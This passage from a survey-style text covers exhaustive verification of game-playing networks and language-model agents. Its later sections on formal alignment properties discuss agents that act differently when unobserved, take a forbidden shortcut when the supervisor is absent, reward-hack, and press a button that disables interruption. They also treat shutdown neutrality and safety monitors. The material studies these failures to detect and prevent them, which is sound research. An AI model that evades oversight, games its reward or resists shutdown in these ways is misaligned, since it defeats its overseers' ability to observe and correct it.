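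Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, states the condition for a correct move. Let v(s) be the value of position s to the player about to move, which is +1 if that player can force a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A move a that leads from s to the position T(s, a) is correct if

−v(T(s, a)) = v(s).

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. With four counters, v is +1. Taking one leaves three, which is worth −1 to the opponent, so the left side is also +1. Taking two leaves two, which is worth +1 to the opponent, so that move turns a win into a loss.

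Chess programmers solve endgames in the same way, starting from every possible checkmate. Public tables cover endgames with up to seven pieces (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022, *On the Road to Perfection?*). Such tables can also give the number of moves to checkmate. For example, a king and rook need at most 16 moves to checkmate a lone king, as Thomas Ströhlein first computed in a 1970 thesis.

Researchers distinguish three levels of solution. A game is *ultra-weakly solved* if we know the result of perfect play from the start but not how to achieve it, as with Hex on large boards. It is *weakly solved* if we also have a strategy that achieves this result from the start. It is *strongly solved* if we know the result from every position that can arise, as with the seed-sowing game awari.

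### Proofs that skip most positions

Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) weakly solved checkers in *Checkers Is Solved*, proving that perfect play leads to a draw. Working backwards, they built a table of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, which is about one in 13 million of the game's approximately 5 × 10^20 positions. Garrido Merchán incorrectly describes the 39 trillion as all the legal positions in checkers.

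For positions with more pieces, they searched forwards from the start until the lines of play reached the table. To prove that a player can at least draw, the search needs only one good move for that player in each position, but it must consider every reply by the opponent. If each position offers eight moves, 20 turns produce about 10^18 lines of play, but considering only one move on every second turn reduces this to about 10^9. The forward search covered roughly 10^14 positions, so the proof covered only about one position in 4 million, even counting the positions in the table.

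*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) proved that Othello is also a draw. The proof required solving 1.5 billion positions with 36 of the 64 squares still empty, which meant searching about 1.5 × 10^18 positions, or fewer than one in 6 billion of the estimated total. Much of the work went into positions where one side was clearly ahead, because a proof cannot assume a result, however obvious it looks.

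These proofs cover only what can happen under a chosen strategy, like the search of the delivery robot's six reachable states. Takizawa's program never loses from the starting position, but it may miss a win if the opponent blunders. The checkers proof has the same limitation.

Both proofs also depend on the computers having made no error that changes the result. Schaeffer and colleagues verified their results and had some of the computations independently confirmed. Both papers add that an undetected error would be very unlikely to change the final result, but this is a probabilistic argument and not part of the proof.

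### Networks written by a language model

Garrido Merchán had the language model Claude Sonnet 5 write every weight of nine game-playing networks, and reused a tenth network from earlier work. This technique is called *weight-space programming*, a term in the title of Gross's paper on taxi networks. Claude could run code and solve a game in advance, but it could not train the networks on examples.

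Each network receives the position as zeros and ones and gives every move a score. A single ReLU unit can check several conditions at once. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) is 1 if all three inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Claude built units like this to detect features such as a move that completes a line, and gave the most important features by far the largest weights. In tic-tac-toe, winning therefore outranks blocking, and blocking outranks taking the centre. Where these rules gave a wrong move, an extra unit detects that one position and forces the right move.

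Six of the networks played games small enough to check in every reachable position. All six passed when compared with separately written solvers.

| Game | Positions | Stored exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Nim, three heaps of up to 7 | 512 | 0 |
| Wythoff's game, two heaps of up to 7 | 64 | 57 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 4,520 | 80 |
| Dots and Boxes, 2 × 2 boxes | 4,095 | 556 |
| Othello, 4 × 4 board | 53,651 | 2,537 |
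| Connect Four, 4 × 5 board, three in a row | 104,399 | 751 |

Garrido Merchán concludes that the networks are exact where one look at the position can certify the best move. But only the Nim network was exact without stored exceptions. The Wythoff network is almost entirely a table, because the game's losing positions depend on the golden ratio, which no fixed set of simple units reproduces for heaps of every size. In Dots and Boxes, the rule "complete a box if you can" is sometimes wrong, and exceptions cover 13.6% of positions.

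A perfect final score was to be expected, because an exhaustive comparison can find every exception and the network can store each one. Christensen and colleagues used the same kind of correction for collision-avoidance networks. The number of exceptions is more informative because it measures how much of the game the rules get right without help, which in Connect Four was over 99% of positions.

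### Good moves that never win

Two more networks play a king and rook, or a king and queen, against a lone king. Neither has any stored exceptions. The percentages in the first three rows below cover every relevant position. The last row comes from 3,000 games against an opponent that always chose the reply that was worst for the network.

| Test | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses a legal move | 100% | 100% |
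| Checkmates at once when it can | 84.9% | 100% |
| Gets closer to mate | 7.0% | 39.1% |
| Wins the game | 0.57% | 9.13% |

The rook network gave away its rook in 58.5% of games. In all 144,508 positions where the queen network was to move, it never let the opponent take the queen or escape with a stalemate. All these positions are winning, so every move it chose preserved the win, satisfying −v(T(s, a)) = v(s). Yet it failed to checkmate in 91% of games, even with a limit three times as long as the longest mate requires.

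The condition only requires each move to keep the win available. This is enough in the counter game, because the heap shrinks every turn and the game must end. In chess, though, a player can shuffle the queen back and forth in a winning position forever, so each move must also reduce the distance to mate to guarantee a win.

Storing the distance to mate for every position solves this problem. In a separate attempt at the same task, Claude Opus 5 built two versions of each endgame network. The compact, rule-based version had to estimate progress from the placement of the pieces, and it could force mate against every defence from only 8.7% of the rook positions and 29.2% of the queen positions. The other version used distances already computed by a backward search, so it only had to choose a move that lowered the distance. It won from every position, in at most 16 moves with the rook and 10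 with the queen.

Garrido Merchán attributes the failures partly to the architecture, because a network that runs once per move cannot search ahead. But the network with the table also runs once per move, and it plays perfectly. As Garrido Merchán acknowledges, the results show a limit on the compact rules that the models learned, but leave open whether a small network could play these endgames perfectly.

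The remaining two networks played Connect Four and Othello on full-sized boards, which are too large to check exhaustively. They won 86% to 99.8% of games against random play but lost all 1,600 games against programs that searched three or four moves ahead. Opus's networks for the same games won 27% and 33% of games against programs that searched four moves ahead. The two sets of search programs evaluated positions differently, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they show that such networks do not always lose to a search.

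The solver used to check a network can also be wrong. In another attempt, a second instance of Sonnet 5 wrote a rook network and a solver that both wrongly treated it as illegal for the lone king to capture an undefended rook. An exhaustive check of the network's own moves missed the error, which appeared only in complete games. In the main experiment, the solver's position counts matched published figures and the counts from solvers written by other models, so a similar error there is less likely.

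### Trained players against perfect play

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself, following the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a search uses both to explore continuations. Haque and colleagues tested 2021 versions on all non-trivial positions in nine endgames with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Their results, totalled over the nine endgames, are as follows.

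| Player | Mistakes in 54,031 three-piece positions | Mistakes in 20.6 million four-piece positions |
|---|---|---|
| Early network, no search | 568 | 2,061,880 (10%) |
| Early network, 400 search steps | 13 | 171,936 (0.8%) |
| Strong network, no search | 5 | 47,581 (0.2%) |
| Strong network, 400 search steps | 0 | 714 (0.003%) |

The strongest player therefore made a mistake in about one in 29,000 four-piece positions. The full comparison found all 714 mistakes, while a random sample of 1,000 positions would have only a 3% chance of including one.

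Mistakes tend to be more common in rarer kinds of position. When a queen plays against a rook, only 3.4% of the positions are draws, and the strong network without search went wrong in about 2% of these, compared with about 0.15% of the wins. Haque and colleagues also found that the network tended to make more mistakes at distances from the end of the game where there were few positions. Search corrected all the mistakes close to the end, but some remained further away.

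Search sometimes leads the program to a worse move. In one position, the network's first choice was a winning pawn move, but with up to 1,600 search steps the program chose a king move that only draws. It returned to the pawn move after about 2,700 steps.

This way of counting mistakes also misses the problem with the hand-written queen network, which would get a perfect score. Haque and colleagues did not measure how often Leela keeps a win but moves further from mate, leaving that to future work.

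*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compares Leela with Stockfish, another leading chess program, and adds a 1% sample of positions from six five-piece endgames. Without search, Leela's network made mistakes in 1.3% of winning positions and Stockfish's in 1.5%. Some of the mistakes came in positions that human players rarely get wrong. When White had a queen and a rook against a single pawn, the pawn was under attack in 87% of the positions Stockfish got wrong. These error rates are for older versions of both programs, but the same tables can be used to test any later version.

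### A simple rule that training missed

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The player to move is losing exactly when the heap sizes, written in binary one above the other, have an even number of ones in every column. With heaps of 1, 2 and 3 (01, 10 and 11), each column has two ones, so the player to move is losing.

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained AlphaZero-style players on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. With five heaps, the network predicted the winner correctly in 90% of positions. Accuracy fell to just over 60% with six heaps and about 50% with seven, which is no better than guessing.

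Even with five heaps, the network played the opening position well but made serious mistakes in other positions. In the opening position, it gave the winning move a probability of 97.9%. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave 97.4% to taking eight counters from the last heap, when the only winning move is to take seven. A search of more than 4 million steps did not find that move.

Zhou and Riis call a player a *champion* if it gets the best result from the starting position against any opponent, and an *expert* if it plays correctly in every legal position. The two terms correspond roughly to weakly and strongly solving a game. A champion can steer play towards familiar positions, so winning games is poor evidence that it is also an expert.

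They blame the difficulty on parity, whether a count is odd or even. If part of a Nim position is hidden, the visible part may give no clue about who is winning, so a network that has learned part of the rule gains little from it. In a variant where each player owns separate heaps, parity does not matter and the best strategy is to take one counter at a time. A network trained with the same method learned that strategy within ten rounds.

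Replacing the network with a lookup table gave more mixed evidence. With five heaps, the table chose the right move about twice as often as the network, but it was no better at predicting the winner. Zhou and Riis also acknowledge that they did not try a wide range of network designs and settings.

The Nim network that Claude wrote shows that a network can represent the rule. It has 4,323 weights and plays perfectly, though on a smaller game with three heaps. Its size depends on the number of possible moves, not the number of positions, so the same construction should also work for more heaps. Self-play training did not produce such a solution.

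### Where there is no answer key

A learned player can therefore play well on average and still make mistakes that an exhaustive comparison with the solved game would pinpoint. But few tasks outside games have both exact rules and an agreed way to score the result, and even chess has been completely solved only for positions with seven or fewer pieces.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looked for mistakes by the chess engine Leela without knowing the correct evaluations. If a chess position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating the board cannot change who is winning. The paper compared Leela's evaluations of 200,000 generated positions of this kind before and after rotating or mirroring the board. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, the evaluation changed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of positions, or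 about 180. Eight times as much search reduced the number of inconsistencies by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

The same approach works for predictions that nobody can check yet. For example, the world record for the 100 metres can only get faster, so a forecast for a later year should never be slower than one for an earlier year. GPT-4, then a leading language model, broke rules like this when it forecast sporting records. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. A model can also pass the check by making the same mistake in both answers.

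## Can language-model agents be checked in small environments?

Few tasks outside games have exact rules, but researchers can write a small world with exact rules and let a language model act in it. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb built a tool that checks every decision the model makes in such a world. The search is the same as for the delivery robot, except that the tool gets each action from the language model instead of a written rule.

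### One prompt per state

The tool starts from the initial state and repeats four steps:

1. A template turns the state into a prompt, which explains the task, gives the current state and asks for the name of an action.
2. The language model replies.
3. A parser looks for an action in the reply. If it finds no valid one, the tool can use a default action.
4. The tool adds the states that this action can lead to, then moves on to the next new state.

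The policy is therefore π(s) = O(f(I(s))), where I turns state s into a prompt, f is the language model and O is the parser. When no new states are left, the tool passes the Markov chain to Storm, a probabilistic model checker (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*), which computes the probability of the event over the whole chain.

The tool uses only the model's answers, so the size of the network doesn't affect what the result covers. Network size and reply length do affect how long the check takes. The largest completed check took 678 seconds for 691 states, or about one second per state. A small model that reasons at length before answering took more than four hours for 17 states.

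### What the checks found

Gross and colleagues tested five open models in three small environments and compared the models with small networks trained on each task. The table gives the probability of failure, with the number of reachable states in brackets.

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into water on Frozen Lake | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6) | 0.98 (17) | no result after 5 hours |
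| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11) | 0.97 (17) | 0.15 (691) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (94) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (48) |
| Mistral 7B | 1 (11) | 0 (4) | 0 (48) |
| Trained network | 0 (252) | 0.18 (14) | 0 (130) |

These models were small even for 2025, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the prompts were not optimised. The results are therefore weak evidence of what current models can do.

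Frozen Lake is a 4 × 4 grid of ice with four holes. The agent starts in one corner and must reach a frisbee in the opposite corner. Each move goes in the chosen direction only one time in three, and otherwise the agent slides sideways. An agent that moved at random would fall into a hole with probability 0.986, so four of the language models did barely better than chance. The trained network did as well as any policy can, because no policy can reach the frisbee with probability above 14/17, or about 0.82.

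Mistral 7B never fell in, but it never got to the frisbee either. It reached only 4 states, and any route to the frisbee crosses at least 7 cells. It must have chosen "up" in every cell of the top row, because on this map that is the only way to rule out falling in. An agent that does this can only stay put or slide along the edge.

A better property would require the agent to stay out of the water until it reaches the frisbee. Gross uses "until" properties of this kind and, for comparison, has Storm compute the highest probability that any policy could achieve. Under this property, Mistral would score 0, when the best possible score is 0.82.

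The taxi results have a similar weakness. The only goal in the prompt was to reach the petrol station before running out of fuel. The prompt did not mention passengers, so the two models that scored 0 may never have carried any. DeepSeek-R1 also gave an invalid answer in two of its six states, so the default action may have contributed to its perfect score. The check covers the prompt template, the model and the parser together, so changing any of them requires a new check.

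### What one check covers

Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always got the same reply. A deployed model may be less consistent. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) tests newer models against Storm's results and describes these models as only "near-deterministic" even when they always choose the most likely token. If one reply in 1,000 differs from the one the tool recorded, a run of 100 steps has about a 10% chance of departing from the checked policy.

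Asking a language model for its move several times and taking the majority answer gives a more stable policy, but it hides the other answers. *Where to Search* (Song, 2025) did this with several models that had to move towards a target on a 5 × 5 grid. In the paper's example, every majority move led closer to the target, but a model that moved the wrong way 40% of the time could produce the same majority moves.

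The check also covers only one wording of the prompt. On Frozen Lake, the agent chooses a move in 11 cells, so a second wording requires at most 11 more queries. If each run keeps the same wording throughout, the tool can check two chains. If the wording can change at every step, there are up to 2^11, or 2,048, combinations. Storm can find the worst combination without trying them all by treating the choice of wording as an action in a Markov decision process.

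Checking the two wordings separately would not be enough in that case. Suppose one wording makes a robot pass a pillar on the left and the other makes it pass on the right. Each wording is safe alone, but a robot that keeps switching between them can drive into the pillar. Ten phrases with two variants each would give 1,024 wordings and about 11,000 queries, which would take about three hours at one query a second. Free text typed by users cannot be listed this way.

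Memory multiplies the number of states. If the agent can leave itself a yes-or-no note for the next step, the same cell with a different note is a different state, because the model may act differently there. One such note raises the maximum on Frozen Lake from 17 states to 34, and 20 notes raise it to about 18 million. Checking them all at one state a second would take more than 200 days. The search visits only the notes that the model writes, so the real number could be much lower, but nobody can know that without running the search.

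Finally, somebody has to write the world by hand, and the result does not carry over to ice with a different slip rate.

### Checking the tree of possible outputs

A language model normally chooses each token at random, using probabilities that it computes from the text so far. Fixing the seed removes this randomness. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, instead check the random process itself, for one starting text at a time. (PCTL is a temporal logic for statements about probabilities.)

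In their model, each state is a text, and each transition adds one token with the probability that the language model gives it. A separate program scores every text, for example by counting male and female words. Storm then computes the probability that the score passes a given limit.

The full tree of texts would be far too large, so the tool trims it. At each step, it keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold α, but never more than k tokens. A single dead-end state stands for all the other tokens. Each branch stops after at most L tokens.

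One test started from the words "The player won because", with α = 0.8, k = 15 and L = 5. For Mistral 7B, the tree had about 255,000 states and took 13 hours to build and check. The probability that a text leaned towards male words was 0.0365, compared with 0.003 for female words.

These figures are exact for the trimmed tree but are only lower bounds for the language model. If every step keeps 80% of the probability, five steps keep 0.8^5, or 33%. The tool never examines the other 67%, so the true probability of a male-leaning text could be as high as 0.71. A test of reading ease used α = 0.6 over ten tokens, which can leave as little as 0.6% of the probability in the tree, or less where the limit of three tokens per step applied.

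This matters most for rare harms, because the unlikely tokens that lead to them are dropped first. Keeping more tokens quickly adds states to check. For a tree only two tokens deep, raising k from 9 to 32,000 increased the number of states from 499 to 9,637, while the computed probability rose from 0.004 to 0.005.

The result also applies only to the exact starting text. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with synonyms, male-leaning texts were much more likely with "athlete" and "champ" than with "contestant" and "jock".

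The two methods could be combined where replies are short. On Frozen Lake, a tool could read the probabilities of the four possible answers in every cell and build a chain that needs no fixed seed, but the software used to run the models in the Frozen Lake tests did not provide these probabilities. If a model writes thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, the tree is again too large, and someone would have to estimate the probability of each action by sampling. Storm can work with ranges of probabilities, so its result could include the uncertainty in these estimates.

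### Agents that use tools

An agent that searches the web or handles customer accounts works in an environment much larger than a 16-cell map. But developers sometimes fix in advance which steps the agent can take and which step can follow which. These steps form a workflow graph, and *Agentproof* (2026) describes a tool that checks such graphs exhaustively.

Suppose a customer service agent can look up an order, ask a manager for approval or send a refund, and must never send a refund without approval. The tool turns this rule into a small automaton that tracks whether the manager has given approval. It then combines the automaton with the graph and searches every reachable combination of the two. If it finds a refund sent without approval, some route through the graph breaks the rule.

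This check doesn't need to query the language model, because it covers every branch the model might choose. Its result holds even if the developer replaces the model, as long as the software enforces the graph. But it doesn't cover what the model writes at each step, such as the size of the refund. It can also flag a route the model would never take.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify or enforce safe behaviour in language-model agents. Fifteen used methods that work before the agent acts, and most of those methods needed a finite workflow graph fixed in advance. Only one of the 38 studies used a probabilistic model, although a later search found eligible studies that the review had missed.

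### Chains estimated from logs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), the only probabilistic study in that review, estimates its Markov chain from records of past runs. In its household example, the method reduces each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of these facts is a state, and the method counts how often one state follows another. From the state with the stove off and the agent in the kitchen, 31 of 184 recorded transitions led to the stove being on, so the chain gives that transition a probability of 17%. A model checker then computes, for each state, the probability that an agent starting there stays safe.

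The last calculation covers the whole chain, but the chain includes only what the logs recorded. The original delivery robot strands itself if it finds the door open. If the logs hold 50 of its trips and the door was shut every time, the estimated chain has no open door, and the model checker computes a stranding probability of exactly 0.

ProbGuard can reduce this problem by adding one imaginary observation to every transition that its designers consider possible. After 50 trips with the door shut, this would give the open door a probability of 1 in 52, although the true probability is 1 in 100. The logs would still contain nothing about what the robot does after it finds the door open.

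Wang and colleagues recorded 30 runs for each household task. They calculate that they would need 530 to 100,000 runs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the computed probabilities are within 0.1 of the true ones. Even then, the guarantee would hold only if the chosen facts capture everything about the past that affects what the agent does next.

The estimates still helped reduce unsafe behaviour. An agent running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, behaved unsafely in 40.6% of the household tests. With a monitor that warned the agent whenever the estimated probability of staying safe fell below 0.9, this dropped to 14.1%, and the share of completed tasks fell from 59.4% to 47.7%. Stopping the agent instead of warning it cut unsafe behaviour to 2.6%, but the agent completed only 10.4% of its tasks.

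*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) tests whether an estimated chain fits the logs before using it. One test compares how long successful runs take in the chain and in the logs. The other checks whether knowing the previous state, as well as the current one, helps to predict the next. In 15 artificial sets of runs where the previous state did matter, the first test accepted every chain and the second rejected every one. A chain can therefore match how long successful runs take and still wrongly assume that only the current state matters. The method also predicted success rates in new artificial runs to within about 0.05, but the paper reports no tests on full logs from real agent benchmarks.

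Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, try to recover the missing memory from the logs. A language model first sorts the agent's actions and the computer's responses into categories. A learning algorithm then arranges the runs in a tree and merges points that tend to have similar futures. Two moments that look alike but usually lead to different behaviour can therefore remain separate states.

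Each chain was learned from 20 runs of an agent that looks for security holes in computers. In one task, every path in the chain led to success. But 20 successes in 20 independent runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence, and model checking the chain cannot lower that limit.

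## Which alignment properties can be stated precisely enough to check?

Falling into water and running out of fuel are easy to define. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, also want to know whether a system lets people switch it off and whether it behaves differently when nobody is watching. They can write some of these properties as formulas, and the form of the formula determines what a checker has to search.

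| Requirement | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter a bad state | □ ¬bad | The robot never hits anyone |
| Reach the goal without harm on the way | ¬harm U goal | It delivers the parcel and hits nobody before then |
| Keep harm below a probability | P≤0.01(◇ harm) | It hits someone on at most one trip in 100 |
| Always permit shutdown | □(request → ○ off) | Whenever someone presses the stop button, it is off one step later |
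| Do not change behaviour when observed | ∀π ∀π′: □(x(π) = x(π′)) → □(a(π) = a(π′)) | It drives the same way whether or not a camera is recording |

Here □ means "always", ◇ "at some point", ○ "one step later", U "until", ¬ "not" and → "implies". In the last row, π and π′ are any two runs, x is everything the system receives except signs that someone is watching, and a is what the system does.

A single run can violate a "never" property, but an agent can satisfy such a property without ever reaching its goal, as Mistral 7B did on Frozen Lake. An "until" property rules that out. But an agent can reach its goal unsafely. Gross had language models write six taxi networks to complete two jobs. All six completed both with probability 1, but two always broke the fuel-reserve rule on the way. An "until" property also places no limits on what happens after the goal is reached. When Gross added a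 third job, two of the six networks never completed it.

No single run breaks a probability bound, so the checker has to add up the probabilities of all the runs that end in harm.

A robot can satisfy the shutdown formula by keeping people away from the stop button. The designer can close this loophole by adding a "never" property, for example that the robot never blocks or disables the button. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) sets a stricter requirement, that agents neither seek nor avoid interruptions. To tell whether an agent is avoiding an interruption, we have to compare two runs, one in which it can be interrupted and one in which it can't.

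### Watched and unwatched runs

A *hyperproperty* is a property of several runs compared with one another. The requirement not to change behaviour when observed is an example.

Suppose the delivery robot has to cross a courtyard with a flower bed in the middle. A camera at the gate has a light that is on while the camera records. The robot has one bit of memory, which is 1 if the light was on when the robot came through the gate. The table shows two runs that differ only in whether the light was on.

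| Place | Recorded run | Unrecorded run |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | light on, drives forward | light off, drives forward |
| Path | memory 1, drives forward | memory 0, drives forward |
| Flower bed | memory 1, drives round | memory 0, drives across |

Only the two runs together violate the property. The recorded run could have come from a robot that always drives round, and the unrecorded run from one that always drives across. Neither robot reacts to the camera, so both satisfy the property. A tester who judges runs one at a time can therefore never find a violation or rule one out, however many runs there are.

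Testers could compare runs in pairs, but they would have to watch the robot while making it believe that nobody is watching, and they would test only some of the pairs. In a formal model, the checker can switch the light on and off and cover every pair.

Computer security has a close equivalent called *noninterference*, where a secret input does not affect what outsiders can see. *Model Checking Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2021) states it as a condition on all pairs of runs. If the inputs of two runs differ only in the secret, their public outputs must be the same at every step. For the robot, the camera light is the secret and its driving is the public output. Such conditions are called hyperproperties. They can be written in HyperLTL, a notation from *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) that adds "for all runs" and "there is a run" to ordinary temporal logic. *Deciding Hyperproperties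 Combined with Functional Specifications* (2022) lists symmetry and robustness as further examples, so the test that rotated Leela's chessboard was also checking a hyperproperty.

### Checking pairs of states

A model checker can compare two runs of a system by building a larger system that contains two copies of the original. Each state of the larger system is a pair of original states. *Deciding Hyperproperties* (2016) describes this method, which is called *self-composition*. For the robot, the search starts with both copies at the gate, one with the light on and one with it off. The checker moves the copies forward together, gives them the same inputs apart from the light, and looks for a reachable pair in which they act differently. The requirement that the copies never act differently is an ordinary "never" property of the larger system.

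With n states there are at most n² pairs, so 1,000 states give at most a million. The checker can store the policy's action for each state, so it needs to query the policy only once per state. For a language model that takes a second per query, 1,000 states would take about 17 minutes, followed by up to a million quick comparisons. But the earlier world with 86 million states would have up to 7 × 10^15 pairs, which would take nearly 40 years to check at 6 million comparisons a second.

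The search often visits far fewer pairs. If the robot had no memory, both copies would move together until their actions first differed. The checker would then only need to compare the robot's action with the light on to its action with the light off, once per state. Memory makes the problem harder because the copies can store different information long before it affects their actions.

*Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) notes that properties about all pairs of runs belong to the same complexity class as ordinary temporal properties. Policies that choose at random are harder to check, because two runs can differ by chance. One could require that every unrecorded run has the same actions as some recorded run. The checker then has to find a match for each unrecorded run, so searching the pairs is no longer enough. The requirement is also too weak, because a robot that drives across the flower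 bed on nine in ten unrecorded trips and one in a million recorded trips would pass. For a policy without memory, a better check compares the probability of each action in each state when recorded and when unrecorded.

The proof assumes that the model includes every sign the system could use to tell that someone is watching. If the real robot can also hear the guard's radio, a proof about the camera light does not cover the radio. For a language model, the signs might include the wording of a test question, and nobody can list all such signs.

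An agent can also commit a violation without cheating. *Parenting* (2019) trained an agent with human feedback in a small grid where a supervisor was always present, then removed the supervisor. The agent kept to the best route in 96 of 100 trials and ran into a wall in the other four, apparently because the grid now looked different. A check on pairs of runs would report those four too.

### Scoring what the agent cannot see

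The supervisor grid comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments that DeepMind published in 2017. In each environment, the agent learns from a reward, while a hidden *performance function* measures what the designers want. In the supervisor grid, a short route to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. The agent loses 30 points of reward for stepping on it if the supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes. The performance function always deducts the 30 points.

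*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the totals for each route, so we can work out the scores of three policies.

| Policy | Average reward | Average hidden score | Same behaviour when unsupervised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes round | 41 | 41 | yes |
| Takes the shortcut only when unsupervised | 44 | 29 | no |
| Always takes the shortcut | 32 | 17 | yes |

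The policy that cheats earns the most reward, so training on reward favours it. But the policy with the worst hidden score satisfies the hyperproperty, because it steps on the tile whether or not anyone is watching. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) found several language models doing the same. An agent can therefore behave consistently and still be unsafe. If the designers can name the forbidden tile, they can check that the agent never enters it. Comparing watched and unwatched behaviour is more useful when they cannot list everything an agent might do unobserved. They can then judge the behaviour they see and check that it stays the same when they are not watching.

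Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement-learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. Both learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. In another grid, where a boat earned reward for crossing arrows on a race track, both agents went back and forth instead of completing laps. In the shutdown environment, A2C learned to press a button that disabled the interruption. Rainbow ignored the button, as expected from theory, but this required a small change to how it learned from interrupted moves.

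These were measurements of average scores, but the environments are small enough to check exhaustively. A 4 × 5 grid with a supervisor who is either present or absent has at most 40 states. For a policy without memory or randomness, 20 comparisons, one per cell, would show whether the supervisor makes any difference to its actions.

### Two definitions of accepting shutdown

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, propose a different test for shutdown. Their agents collect coins in a grid and can press a button that delays the end of the episode. The idea is to train agents that have no preference about how long they run but still pursue their goals well in whatever time they have. Two formulas measure this. If L is the length of an episode and C is the number of coins collected, then

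Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) × log₂ Pr(L = l)

Usefulness = Σ Pr(L = l) × E(C | L = l) / M(l),

where both sums run over the possible lengths l, and M(l) is the most coins that any policy can expect to collect in l steps. Suppose an episode lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button, and the agent can collect one coin in two steps or two coins in five.

| Policy | Average coins | Usefulness | Neutrality |
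|---|---|---|---|
| Never presses the button | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always presses the button | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Presses it half the time | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

Both measures depend only on probabilities and averages in the induced Markov chain, so a model checker could compute them for a small grid. But they conflict with the DeepMind test, because an agent that always leaves the button alone behaves perfectly by DeepMind's standard and gets the lowest possible Neutrality score.

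Thornley and colleagues reward agents less for repeatedly choosing the same length, hoping that the agents will later be unwilling to give up anything to influence when they shut down. Their agents learned to score well on both measures. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the training to larger neural networks and language models. According to *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, a summary of that work, the trained agents were significantly less likely to sacrifice something to influence their shutdown time in situations unlike their training. This evidence comes from sampled tests. The claim that Neutrality in a grid leads to accepting shutdown elsewhere rests on a theoretical argument, which cannot be verified by checking the grid.

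*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that neutral agents can perform much worse. If pressing the button gave access to 100 coins instead of two, the neutral agent would still stop early half the time and collect 50.5 on average. Its Usefulness would remain 1, because Usefulness compares it only with policies that run for the same time. The paper also distinguishes an agent that prolongs its run when nobody has asked it to stop from one that defies a request. The formula □(request → ○ off) applies only after a request, so the model has to record whether anyone has made one.

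### Choosing the least bad option

Ethical rules often conflict, so some checks test how an agent ranks its options. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, studied an uncrewed aircraft that had to make an emergency landing. A program of explicit rules chose the landing site. Its ethical policy ranked harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property.

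There were four possible landing sites: a field with people in it, a field with power lines, an empty road and an empty field. Each was either available or not, which gives at most 16 combinations. The model checker checked them all and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if the empty field is unavailable. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that, for agents of this kind, the checker can run the same program code that will fly the aircraft. This avoids one of the gaps between what is proved and what is deployed that neural network verifiers face.

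The proof takes the ranking and the aircraft's beliefs as given. If the aircraft wrongly believes a field is empty, it can land on people without violating the property.

A ranking can also have consequences its designers did not foresee. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that would not evacuate its residents during a fire at night. It followed the principle of double effect, a rule from Catholic ethics that a bad consequence must never be the means to a good one. The designers had given the lights a value of −1, because they use electricity, and people's safety a value of +10. The residents needed light to leave, so the small harm of using electricity was a means to saving them, and the rule forbade turning the lights on.

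The home had only four options: turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. The designers' mistake had nothing to do with the number of states. They had also tried to verify that the home evacuates in a fire at any time of day. Checking properties about specific situations like this can expose a bad rule, which a proof that the program follows its rules cannot do. Dennis and Fisher report that the original team could not agree on how to fix the example.

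### Obligations and rewards

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a logic with an operator for "ought". Their example is a drone that carries hazardous material to a hospital in high winds. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7, and the shortest route crosses a playground. The obligation to avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75 is

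⊗[α s-stit: P≥0.75(¬◇ playground)],

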